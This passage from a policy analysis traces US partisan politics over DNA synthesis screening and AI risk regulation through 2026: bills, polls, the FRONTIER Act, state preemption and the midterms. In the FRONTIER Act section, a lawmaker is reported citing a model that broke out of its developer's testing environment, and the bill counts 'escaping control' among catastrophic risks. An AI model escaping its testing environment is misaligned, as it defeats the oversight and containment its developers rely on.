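The policy therefore keeps Biden's basic approach and adds outside testing. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but pointed out that its length threshold leaves a gap and that privately funded buyers are exempt. Gronvall worried about the many machines already in laboratories, which the policy does not cover.

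Only Congress can extend the requirement to every buyer. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, list bills going back to 2023. The main ones are:

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act, 2023 | Anna Eshoo and Ed Markey, both Democrats | Require screening | Expired with that Congress |
| H.R. 3029, April 2025 | Andrea Salinas (Democrat) and Rich McCormick (Republican) | Fund research on screening and voluntary standards | Passed the House on July 20, 2026 |
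| S. 3741, January 2026 | Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Require suppliers to screen orders and customers | In a Senate committee |
| H.R. 10197, August 2026 | Members of both parties | Tighten the security of DNA synthesis in commerce | In a House committee |

Cotton, an early promoter of the hypothesis that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, now leads the Senate bill. He and Klobuchar each rank third in their party's Senate leadership, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen synthetic DNA sales. The sponsors' ranks are a better sign for the bill than their number, since AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed only one co-sponsor in April, a Democrat, presumably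 Klobuchar.

H.R. 3029, the bill that has gone furthest, does not regulate anyone. It authorizes $5 million a year for NIST to study screening and bring companies and universities together to agree on good practice. Brian Babin, the Republican who managed the debate, assured colleagues that it "does not create a new regulatory regime," according to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026). Salinas, the only other speaker, talked about jobs and named a DNA company in her Oregon district. Because the bill imposes no requirements and the House approved it by voice vote, its passage is weak evidence that members would accept a requirement.

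Neither bill to make screening compulsory had reached a floor vote by mid-November 2026, and both will expire if they have not become law when this Congress ends in January. NTI, which campaigns for screening, wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. Until Congress passes a law, the rule depends on an executive policy that a later president can revise. Even though the parties agreed, there were 18 months of uncertainty after Trump ordered Biden's version of the policy replaced.

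Other governments are moving in the same direction without a treaty. Britain has voluntary guidance on screening, and the European Union is considering a law that would require it, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world market, so foreign suppliers would have to meet an American requirement to keep those customers. The United States could influence screening abroad this way even after leaving the WHO, though it would have little influence over suppliers that sell only elsewhere.

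### Why some parts divided and others did not

Covid rules affected people's daily lives as earlier biosecurity laws had not. Governments closed schools and churches, and later some employers required vaccination. The political scientists Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger found that in the fall of 2020, a county's vote for Trump and the strength of its teachers' union were better predictors of whether its schools reopened than its number of Covid cases. Supporters of the two parties had different experiences of the same pandemic, which gave them different grievances. Few people will ever order synthetic DNA, so screening those orders can't produce that kind of anger.

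But gain-of-function rules affect even fewer people than screening does, and they became partisan anyway. Personal restrictions cannot explain that directly. Blame probably can, especially blame of a particular American official. In KFF polls of about 1,200 adults each, the share of Republicans who trusted Fauci for reliable information fell from 77 percent in April 2020 to 48 percent that September, while among Democrats it rose from 80 to 86 percent. This was before anyone could get a vaccine and while Trump was president, so neither vaccine mandates nor a Democratic White House caused it. Trump had begun criticizing Fauci, and Fauci had become the face of the restrictions. (Experiments from the same period suggest that experts usually divide the public less than politicians do, but by then many Republicans no longer saw Fauci as only an expert.)

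Blaming a foreign government did not divide the parties in the same way. Both parties voted to release the intelligence on Covid's origin and to stop funding risky work in China. Suspicion of China has also helped screening, since House members had already raised concerns about the Chinese-founded DNA supplier GenScript. The WHO fits this pattern less well, because Trump complained that it favored China, yet Democrats wanted to stay and push for reforms.

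Party cues also had limits. When Trump, whose administration had paid for the Covid vaccines, told supporters in August 2021 to get vaccinated, some of them booed. A Republican leader could encourage distrust of health officials much more easily than he could later persuade supporters to make an exception for vaccines he was proud of.

Mehta and Hopkins attribute the agreement on screening to national security concerns, a series of incidents and unusual support from industry. They work at a center that has long argued for screening, so they have a reason to emphasize its momentum, but industry's support is easy to check. Large suppliers such as Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed bills. Companies that already screen pay for it while some competitors do not, and a law would make them all pay. But industry support wasn't enough to protect mRNA vaccines, which several large drug companies backed.

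Fear of AI has recently become another reason to strengthen biosecurity. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* links the administration's renewed interest in biosecurity, after earlier cuts, to worry that AI could help people carry out biological attacks. People do not yet associate that worry with Covid, and a Republican can support tighter controls because of it without defending any decision made in 2020.

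The closest comparison is between the research ban and the DNA screening policy that came out of Trump's order of May 2025. Both apply to scientists who take federal money, and violators can lose that money for up to five years. The ban stops some projects altogether and is tied to an accusation about how the pandemic began. Screening lets nearly all work continue and involves no such accusation, since no known outbreak has come from mail-order DNA. Either difference could explain the milder reaction to screening, but the policies are too new to show which matters more.

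Screening has also had little publicity. If investigators traced an outbreak to a DNA order, the public would want to know which company filled it and which officials had approved that company, and NIST could face the kind of partisan criticism the NIH faced in 2021. A law requiring screening would also create opponents that voluntary screening doesn't have, because small suppliers would find the checks harder to afford than Twist would.

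## AI risk regulation and the American parties, 2017 to 2026

Members of both parties formed an AI caucus in the House of Representatives in 2017, and senators formed one in 2019. For several years neither party had a settled position on AI. By September 2026 Donald Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as a "hoax," and the Democratic leader in the House wanted to slow AI development. Yet the Republican leader of the Senate was working with a Democrat on a bill to regulate frontier AI, and large majorities of both parties had favored safety rules in polls the year before.

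### Four triggers of partisanship

Between 2019 and 2022, state legislatures considered about 150 bills on AI, and some passed easily with votes from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examine why, using a survey of state legislators and the debates over laws in three states. They identify four triggers that can turn a new subject into a party dispute:

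- **Problem definition:** what lawmakers say is wrong. Secret algorithms were a new complaint, but the parties already disagreed about racial bias.
- **Policy tool:** what the law makes people do. Asking a company to notify customers provokes less opposition than giving an agency power over it.
- **Stakeholders:** who turns up to support or oppose a bill.
- **Policy area:** the existing field, such as policing or insurance, in which lawmakers place the issue.

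| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Software that assesses defendants before trial must be open to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must get applicants' consent before AI reviews their interview videos | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that choose interviewees by AI alone must report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans opposed |
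| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their use of AI for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and public schools must pause purchases of facial recognition | Republicans divided |

Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. At the committee hearing, opponents said the bias was speculative or did not exist, and the bill's Republican sponsor answered that people should at least be able to "see inside the black box." The bill narrowly got out of committee. The sponsor then offered to focus it on transparency, and legislators removed the proof requirement. The new version passed with no votes against it.

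The bill also had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, which played a central part in drafting it. The group's members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and the software was part of a movement to make such releases more common. As with DuPont and the ozone treaty, commercial interest in regulation led Republicans to support a rule they might otherwise have resisted.

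The two Colorado laws make the clearest comparison. The limits on facial recognition were stricter than the insurance law, yet they won more Republican votes. In 2021, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the insurance bill, insurers and chambers of commerce testified against it, and no academics appeared. The next year, six academics supported the limits on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed them, one from a trade association and one from the company Clearview AI.

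Jacobson and colleagues take this as a sign that academics can keep an issue out of party politics. But the first law regulated private companies, while the second restricted government agencies, whose surveillance many Republicans also want to limit. That difference could explain both the votes and the absence of industry lobbyists. The study also covered only bills that became law, so it could not show whether the same triggers had defeated other bills.

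The parties can also agree on a mild rule while disagreeing about what should come next. Republicans may accept a consent form because it implicitly permits the practice, while Democrats accept it as a first step. Jacobson and colleagues call this pseudo-consensus. In Illinois, the agreement began to break down within two years, when the legislature moved from consent to reporting applicants' race.

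### What officials thought

The survey of state legislators, from late 2021 and early 2022, found a similar pattern:

| View | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Would support privacy legislation | 61% | 70% | 9 points |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 38% | 67% | 29 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 31% | 28% | 3 points |
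| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 18% | 51% | 33 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 29% | 65% | 36 points |

Most of the Republicans who did not want formal regulation still wanted some government oversight. Only 8 percent of Republicans preferred to let the industry regulate itself.

The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators and got 129 replies, or about 2 percent. Those who replied probably care more about AI policy than their colleagues do. The sample also had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the sampling error on each gap is roughly 18 points either way. The three large gaps are too wide to be chance, but the small ones could easily be somewhat wider or not exist.

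A larger survey of local officials supports the distinction between worrying about AI and wanting government to act. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Democrats and Republicans expected mostly similar harms and benefits, but Democrats more strongly supported a wide range of policies, from safety regulation to higher corporate taxes.

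Between the two surveys, Republican support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 percent and Democratic support from 75 to 84 percent, which cut the gap from 32 points to 16. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the surveys, so a visible advance in AI may bring Republicans toward regulation, though Democrats started so high that they had less room to move. The survey question also did not include an agency or penalty, the details that divided the state legislators.

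### Biden's order and the 99–1 vote

In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The order also covered civil rights, workers and consumer protection, which tied AI safety to issues on which the parties already disagreed. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas." Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

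The next month Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The administration later renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests AI models, but its name no longer includes "safety", a word Republicans had come to associate with Biden's policy.

Republicans were less united about state laws. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

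The vote count exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort in the Senate, voted to remove his own provision once it was clearly going to fail. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had just abandoned a compromise with him, partly because she wanted to protect a state law against AI imitations of musicians. The provision would also have banned state rules without setting federal ones, so a senator could oppose it and still want a single national standard.

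Republican resistance defeated the proposed ban on state AI laws, but the Republicans who defended the clean energy credits in the same bill mostly gave in. One reason may be that Trump had campaigned against wind power and electric cars but had made no comparable promise about state AI laws. Republican governors also objected to losing their powers, which made it politically safer for Republican senators to oppose the ban.

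*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second attempt at preemption that November, which also failed. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't override a state law by executive order alone, so the main decision remained with Congress.

### Money from AI companies and their critics

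In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored light regulation. Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded a rival network called Public First to support candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026.

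Both networks set up separate funds for Republican and Democratic candidates. Their donors apparently thought neither party had settled its position on the issue. Fossil fuel money in the 1990s, by contrast, increasingly went to one party.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund aligned with Trump (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for the AI industry*). The donation was personal, though voters may not distinguish it from OpenAI's position. Anthropic, meanwhile, was in a long dispute with the Pentagon over limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If Republicans come to see OpenAI as friendly and Anthropic as hostile, they may judge safety proposals by which company supports them.

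### The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI called for slower or more careful AI development. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, contrasts their call with Trump's response. In Ireland on September 13, Trump said "a lot of negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

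David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the more serious argument that companies worried about the pace of AI could slow down by themselves, without using the government to force competitors to do the same. Some of Trump's allies in Silicon Valley also suspect the big developers of wanting rules that would protect them from smaller rivals. Vance warned of this as a senator.

The suspicion is reasonable, since DuPont had commercial reasons to want limits on CFCs. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and the danger it fears would then come from another developer's model. A rule that applies to all developers removes that disadvantage. Whether it also protects large companies depends on details such as how big a developer has to be before the strictest duties apply.

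Democrats agreed that AI was an urgent issue but disagreed on what to do about it. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted to "slow down the pace of development." Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and pausing advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a bipartisan select committee, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted OpenAI to submit its models to federal safety reviews. Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority.

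The alarm in Congress was mostly among Democrats, according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*. That resembles the early stage of issue ownership. If Merkley and Stecula's findings on climate carry over, warnings from Obama, Jeffries and Sanders could make Republican voters more skeptical. The difference so far is that Republican politicians are also giving warnings:

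- John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said of rules for frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me," though he wanted a "light touch."
- Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating AI's "existential risk." He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
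- John Kennedy of Louisiana, who had led Republicans on the refrigerant law of 2020, planned a bill requiring an AI "kill switch."
- Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that "we must slow down development."

Hawley and Kennedy don't fit the four triggers well, because a kill switch is not a mild policy tool. Trump's position doesn't fit either. State legislators in 2019 had no instructions from a president about AI, so Jacobson and colleagues had little chance to measure how much a president's cue would matter. In 2026 that cue may have mattered more than the wording of any bill. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, conceded that "we may need to do something" but rejected an emergency pause and echoed Sacks's argument. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the companies to hold a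 summit first.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill with sponsors from both parties is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Larger companies have more duties:

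| Developer | Size | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any size | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, register with the government and pass an annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety measures continuously |

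The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

If the danger is imminent, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, after which renewal would require a new finding. The company could appeal, and a violation could cost up to $10 million a day. Most of the bill consists of reporting and auditing requirements, but this power is much stronger, and many Republicans might be expected to dislike it.

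The FRONTIER Act's sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Trahan's office, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for sparing small companies "unnecessary federal red tape." Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. People who agree on reactors also do so for different reasons, but the agreement on this bill also fits the description of pseudo-consensus, since Franklin and Subramanyam probably want different things to happen next.

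The proposed regulator would have little protection from a change of government. An under secretary appointed by the secretary of commerce would write the rules and license the outside assessors. That officer would lack even the fixed term and limits on party membership that Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The assessors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two administrations could give them very different guidance.

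### The price of a federal standard

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Its sponsors are aiming at recent laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, apply their general laws and regulate how people use AI. Their attorneys general could receive reports and help enforce the federal rules.

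This is narrower than Obernolte and Trahan's first proposal. Their draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter."

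Views on preemption therefore only partly follow party lines. Republican leaders and the White House have pushed hardest for it, and the strictest laws at stake come from states that Democrats govern. But conservatives such as Roy want to preserve state power, and Democrats such as Trahan are willing to give up some state laws in exchange for federal ones. The dispute is mostly about how much federal regulation states should get in return for giving up their own laws. In July 2025, almost nobody voted for preemption that offered no federal regulation in return.

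The Senate negotiations faced the same problem. Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working with Cruz on a bill that would make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight. Basu calls the bill a narrow plan to test models and report dangers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a stronger draft that would create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The accounts may differ because the senators had not settled the text.

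On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce their bill within a week. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the parties still had no agreement and that a committee could not take up the bill until after the election.

| Proposal | Supporters | Position in the fall of 2026 |
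|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House | Introduced in July, with no plan for a vote before the election |
| Senate bill on frontier models | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Talks stalled in late September |
| AI safety bill | Hawley and Blumenthal | No timetable for a vote |
| Kill switch bill | Kennedy | No timetable for a vote |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | No timetable for a vote |
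| Easier lawsuits against AI developers | A House Democrat | Draft in October |

Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own plan for catastrophic risks on the same day the draft on lawsuits came out, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Once the talks stalled, each party had less reason to limit itself to what the other might accept. Bills introduced in this Congress will expire in January if they have not become law.

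### The White House accord and the midterms

The White House announced an alternative to legislation on September 29, the same day the Senate talks were reported to have stalled. Under its Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies promised to maintain safeguards, hire outside auditors and have their boards oversee safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had started the discussions on the accord and circulated some of its wording. The accord created no regulator but left open the possibility of a later law.

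Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI." The order did not change what any company had to do. But if Republicans adopt the new term and Democrats don't, voters will be able to tell a speaker's party by which term the speaker uses.

On November 3 Democrats won both houses of Congress, gaining at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the result isn't good evidence of what voters want done about AI. Franzen likewise finds no single Democratic mandate on AI, because the winners came from very different states.

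Forecasts made since then differ mainly in emphasis. Smith expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, expects more scrutiny of data centers and their demand for power, but notes that Trump can still veto any bill. Before the election, Basu thought agreement on federal regulation was unlikely until early 2029, whoever won.

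The Senate seat count supports Basu's view. Democrats, including two independents, held 47 seats before the election, so gaining seven seats and losing none would give them 54. They would need six Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 13 to override a veto. They can hold hearings and demand documents without Republican votes, so oversight will probably change sooner than the law.

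A federal AI standard could still pass as part of a larger bill. Trump signed the 2020 refrigerant law as part of a large spending package, and he might accept AI rules the same way if they came with the preemption of state laws his administration wants. Democrats would then have to decide how many state protections to trade for a federal law that Trump's appointees would enforce for its first two years.

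### Which disagreements follow party lines

Voters have divided much less than politicians. The table gives results from national polls by Gallup and Pew in 2025:

| View | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 79% | 88% | 9 points |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 50% | 51% | 1 point |
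| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 54% | 36% | 18 points |

The parties differ most in how much they trust the country's regulation, and Republicans trust it more, which reverses the usual gap. Trump was president, so many people were probably answering partly about him. Democrats want more rules but doubt the government that would apply them. Republicans might trust it less under a Democratic president, just as their views on environmental spending have changed with the party in the White House.

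An international survey from December 2025 also found little connection between ideology and support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, relied on governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies.

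People on the left and right differed little in these choices. Seeing AI as risky predicted overall support for regulation, but ideology did not. However, this comparison pooled the seven countries, and Americans were only about a seventh of the sample, so a moderate divide in the United States could disappear in the average. The survey also measured ideology rather than party.

All these polls came before September 2026, when Trump and leading Democrats publicly took opposite sides. Opinion on climate change began to divide by party within months of the fight over Kyoto, and Jacobson and colleagues already cite research showing a growing party divide over AI governance. The 2025 figures are therefore best treated as a baseline. A new poll with the same wording would show whether opinion has changed since the September dispute.

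Data centers are a separate dispute that is not clearly partisan. Trump wants companies to build them faster, and Democrats are more likely to demand more scrutiny. But local complaints are about electricity bills, which Republican voters pay too. Kight and colleagues report that Republicans and the White House were eager to assure people that data centers would not raise their costs, and House leaders planned a September vote on a bill for that purpose. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the election.

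Tying safety rules to the dispute over data centers would be risky. Anger about power bills could lead Republican voters to support regulating AI companies. But voters who want the jobs and tax revenue from a data center might then oppose testing models for catastrophic risks, even though the tests would not affect where companies build data centers.

Loyalty to Trump is the clearest dividing line in Congress on AI regulation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of agreement partly to his opposition to regulation. Thune, Hawley and Kennedy have gone further on regulation than the president wants, but none has yet had to vote on an AI safety bill that he had promised to veto.

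## Proposals for keeping AI regulation cross-party, and the case against trying

People who want AI rules to last have received five main pieces of advice on keeping both parties' support. Most of it comes from supporters of regulation, who naturally hope careful advocacy can make a difference. Others think the drawbacks of seeking cross-party support outweigh the benefits, and the Democrats' victory in November 2026 has made that view more attractive.

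### Allies in both parties, and no other causes

Heninger mainly advises AI safety advocates to make allies in both parties early, including congressional staff and think tank analysts. Heninger also warns against mission creep, in which a movement gradually adopts its allies' other causes. If 60 percent of people hold each of three unrelated views, only about 22 percent hold all three. In practice, political views tend to go together, so the people who hold all three will mostly belong to one party.

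The essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety advocates should give up "hobby politics," meaning politics unrelated to AI safety. It imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth, then spends her spare time posting about zoning, which leads her audience to start doubting her warning. The essay accepts that AI safety needs some politics because the movement asks for laws and treaties. But it proposes that organizations take no position on other subjects, that prominent staff keep their unrelated opinions private, and that the movement seek champions on both the left and the right.

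Britain's Climate Change Act supports this advice. Friends of the Earth found a sponsor in each main party and left out nuclear power, and both large parties supported the law for about 17 years. The American climate bill of 2003 counts against the advice, because John McCain, a prominent Republican, championed it and won only six of his party's 51 votes. The ozone treaty also suggests that advocates don't always lose cross-party support by taking up other causes, since the environmental groups behind it campaigned on many other subjects and the Senate approved it 83–0.

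In AI policy, the clearest example of mixing causes is Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered both safety testing and civil rights. Donald Trump might have revoked a narrower order too, just because Biden had signed it. Advocates give up little by talking to both parties, so it is worth doing even without much evidence that it works. Staying silent on other subjects is a bigger sacrifice and needs stronger evidence.

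### Technical and national security arguments

Another approach is to present AI risk as a technical matter or a threat to national security. Kahan takes a version of the technical approach in preferring health boards to legislatures, and Jacobson and colleagues think academics helped keep some state AI laws out of party politics. Mehta and Hopkins attribute much of the agreement on screening synthetic DNA to national security. Stan reports that Ted Cruz has applied the security argument to AI, describing his Senate talks as about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats.

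Congress approved Project BioShield almost unanimously, which shows how well security arguments can work. But in 1997, 26 Republican senators opposed the chemical weapons treaty partly because they thought it would make the country less safe. Technical bodies have a mixed record too. An expert committee kept hepatitis B vaccination uncontroversial for three decades, until a health secretary replaced its members.

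Opponents of AI regulation, including Trump, Cruz and David Sacks, have their own security argument, that strict rules would let China take the lead. When the polling firm Change Research put this trade-off to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority still preferred stricter regulation (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). That is encouraging for advocates of regulation, but voters might answer differently after hearing the argument for months from a president they support.

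Technical questions can also be political. In the Senate talks, the main dispute was who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. If the government can block unsafe models, whoever runs the tests strongly influences which products reach the market.

### Experiments on who endorses a policy

The best evidence that experts divide people less than politicians do is *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022). In August 2020 the researchers surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Each person read a plan for managing Covid-19 that put either public health first, with an 18-month lockdown, or economic recovery first, with a six-month lockdown. The researchers randomly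 attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts.

People rated their support from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). Leaving out centrists, the averages were:

| Who proposed the plan | Average support |
|---|---|
| Politicians from the other side | 0.66 |
| A coalition of both sides | 0.93 |
| Experts | 0.99 |
| Politicians from the reader's own side | 1.00 |

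Experts and cross-party coalitions did about as well as politicians from the reader's own side, as the coalitions' small shortfall was not statistically significant. On these figures, an advocate who leads with experts or with sponsors from both parties, rather than one party's politicians, loses almost nothing among that party's voters and gains about a third of a point among the other's.

The effects were small, however. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, the tendency to favor one's own side's plans explained about half of 1 percent of the variation in people's answers. The plan itself explained about 5 percent, with average support of 1.26 for the public health plan and 0.49 for the economic one. These participants paid far more attention to policy than to party, whereas Cohen's students had done the reverse.

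Party had a much larger effect in a second experiment. Between October 30 and November 15, 2020, Flores and colleagues asked 2,463 of the American participants about plans for sharing vaccines with other countries. Democrats gave an average rating of 1.13 to a plan from Joe Biden and other Democrats, and −0.15 to one from Trump and other Republicans. Republicans gave their own side's plan 1.36 and the Democrats' plan −0.05. This time the tendency to favor one's own side explained 6.5 percent of the variation. Plans from experts or a coalition again won more support overall (0.96) than plans from one party (0.49). The presidential election took place during the survey, which may explain the larger effect of party.

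Experts may be less useful as messengers now than they were in 2020. The partisan gap in confidence in scientists has since grown from 6 points to 25. The participants also read about experts who agreed, whereas AI experts disagree in public about how dangerous the technology is. Each party can find experts it likes, and Kahan's work on the HPV vaccine suggests that experts who seem to share one side's values can divide people the way politicians do.

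Most experiments of this kind probably overstate the effect of a single endorsement. PoliSciData summarizes a study that took 70 real news articles about political proposals, removed the party cues from one version of each, and showed the articles to 12,177 Americans. The cues mostly had modest effects on opinion. But a long political fight repeats the same cues for years, which a single article can't reproduce.

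### Party cues and AI

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, over three rounds, about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. People who saw this warning argued back more, and it made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive, so a conversation that would normally have moved someone's view by 10 points would move it by about seven. The experiment shows that party cues can change how far people trust an AI system, but it didn't measure support for government regulation of AI.

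*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, compares voters' reactions to statements by five public figures. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment," and 44 percent agreed with Josh Hawley that AI works against working people. The investor Marc Andreessen's statement did worst. Each figure said something different, and the Pope's statement was much milder than Hawley's, so the results can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the words.

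Political money may weaken a party's influence on its supporters. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which a party's endorsement moved its supporters less when they learned that lobbyists or donors had influenced the party's position. Both sides of the AI debate now spend heavily on elections, so each can tell voters that politicians backed by the other are doing what their donors want.

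### Acting before the public pays attention

In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht advises safety advocates to avoid drawing public attention to frontier AI regulation for as long as possible. Leicht argues that once voters care strongly about some effect of AI, policy follows their general mood about jobs, prices or big companies, and lawmakers neglect the details. That matters most where a slightly wrong rule could do harm, as Leicht thinks it could for frontier models. Some subjects, such as job losses, will become prominent whatever anyone does, so Leicht recommends that advocates prepare good proposals for politicians to use when they need them.

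Leicht's example of what to avoid is a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Safety advocates helped interest them in AI, but Leicht considers the resulting bill so incoherent that even its supporters defend it only as a way to send a message. Leicht suggests political donors on both sides could instead encourage politicians to talk about something else for a while.

The Kigali Amendment on refrigerants supports this advice, since it won 21 Republican votes in the Senate with little publicity. But years of obscurity did not protect the rules on gain-of-function research once Covid-19 had made the subject famous.

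Delay also has a democratic drawback, as Leicht acknowledges. Leicht thinks it is acceptable for elected representatives to try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. That is a reasonable defense of ordinary committee work, but a weaker defense of donors who have a stake in the rules and pay to keep a subject quiet.

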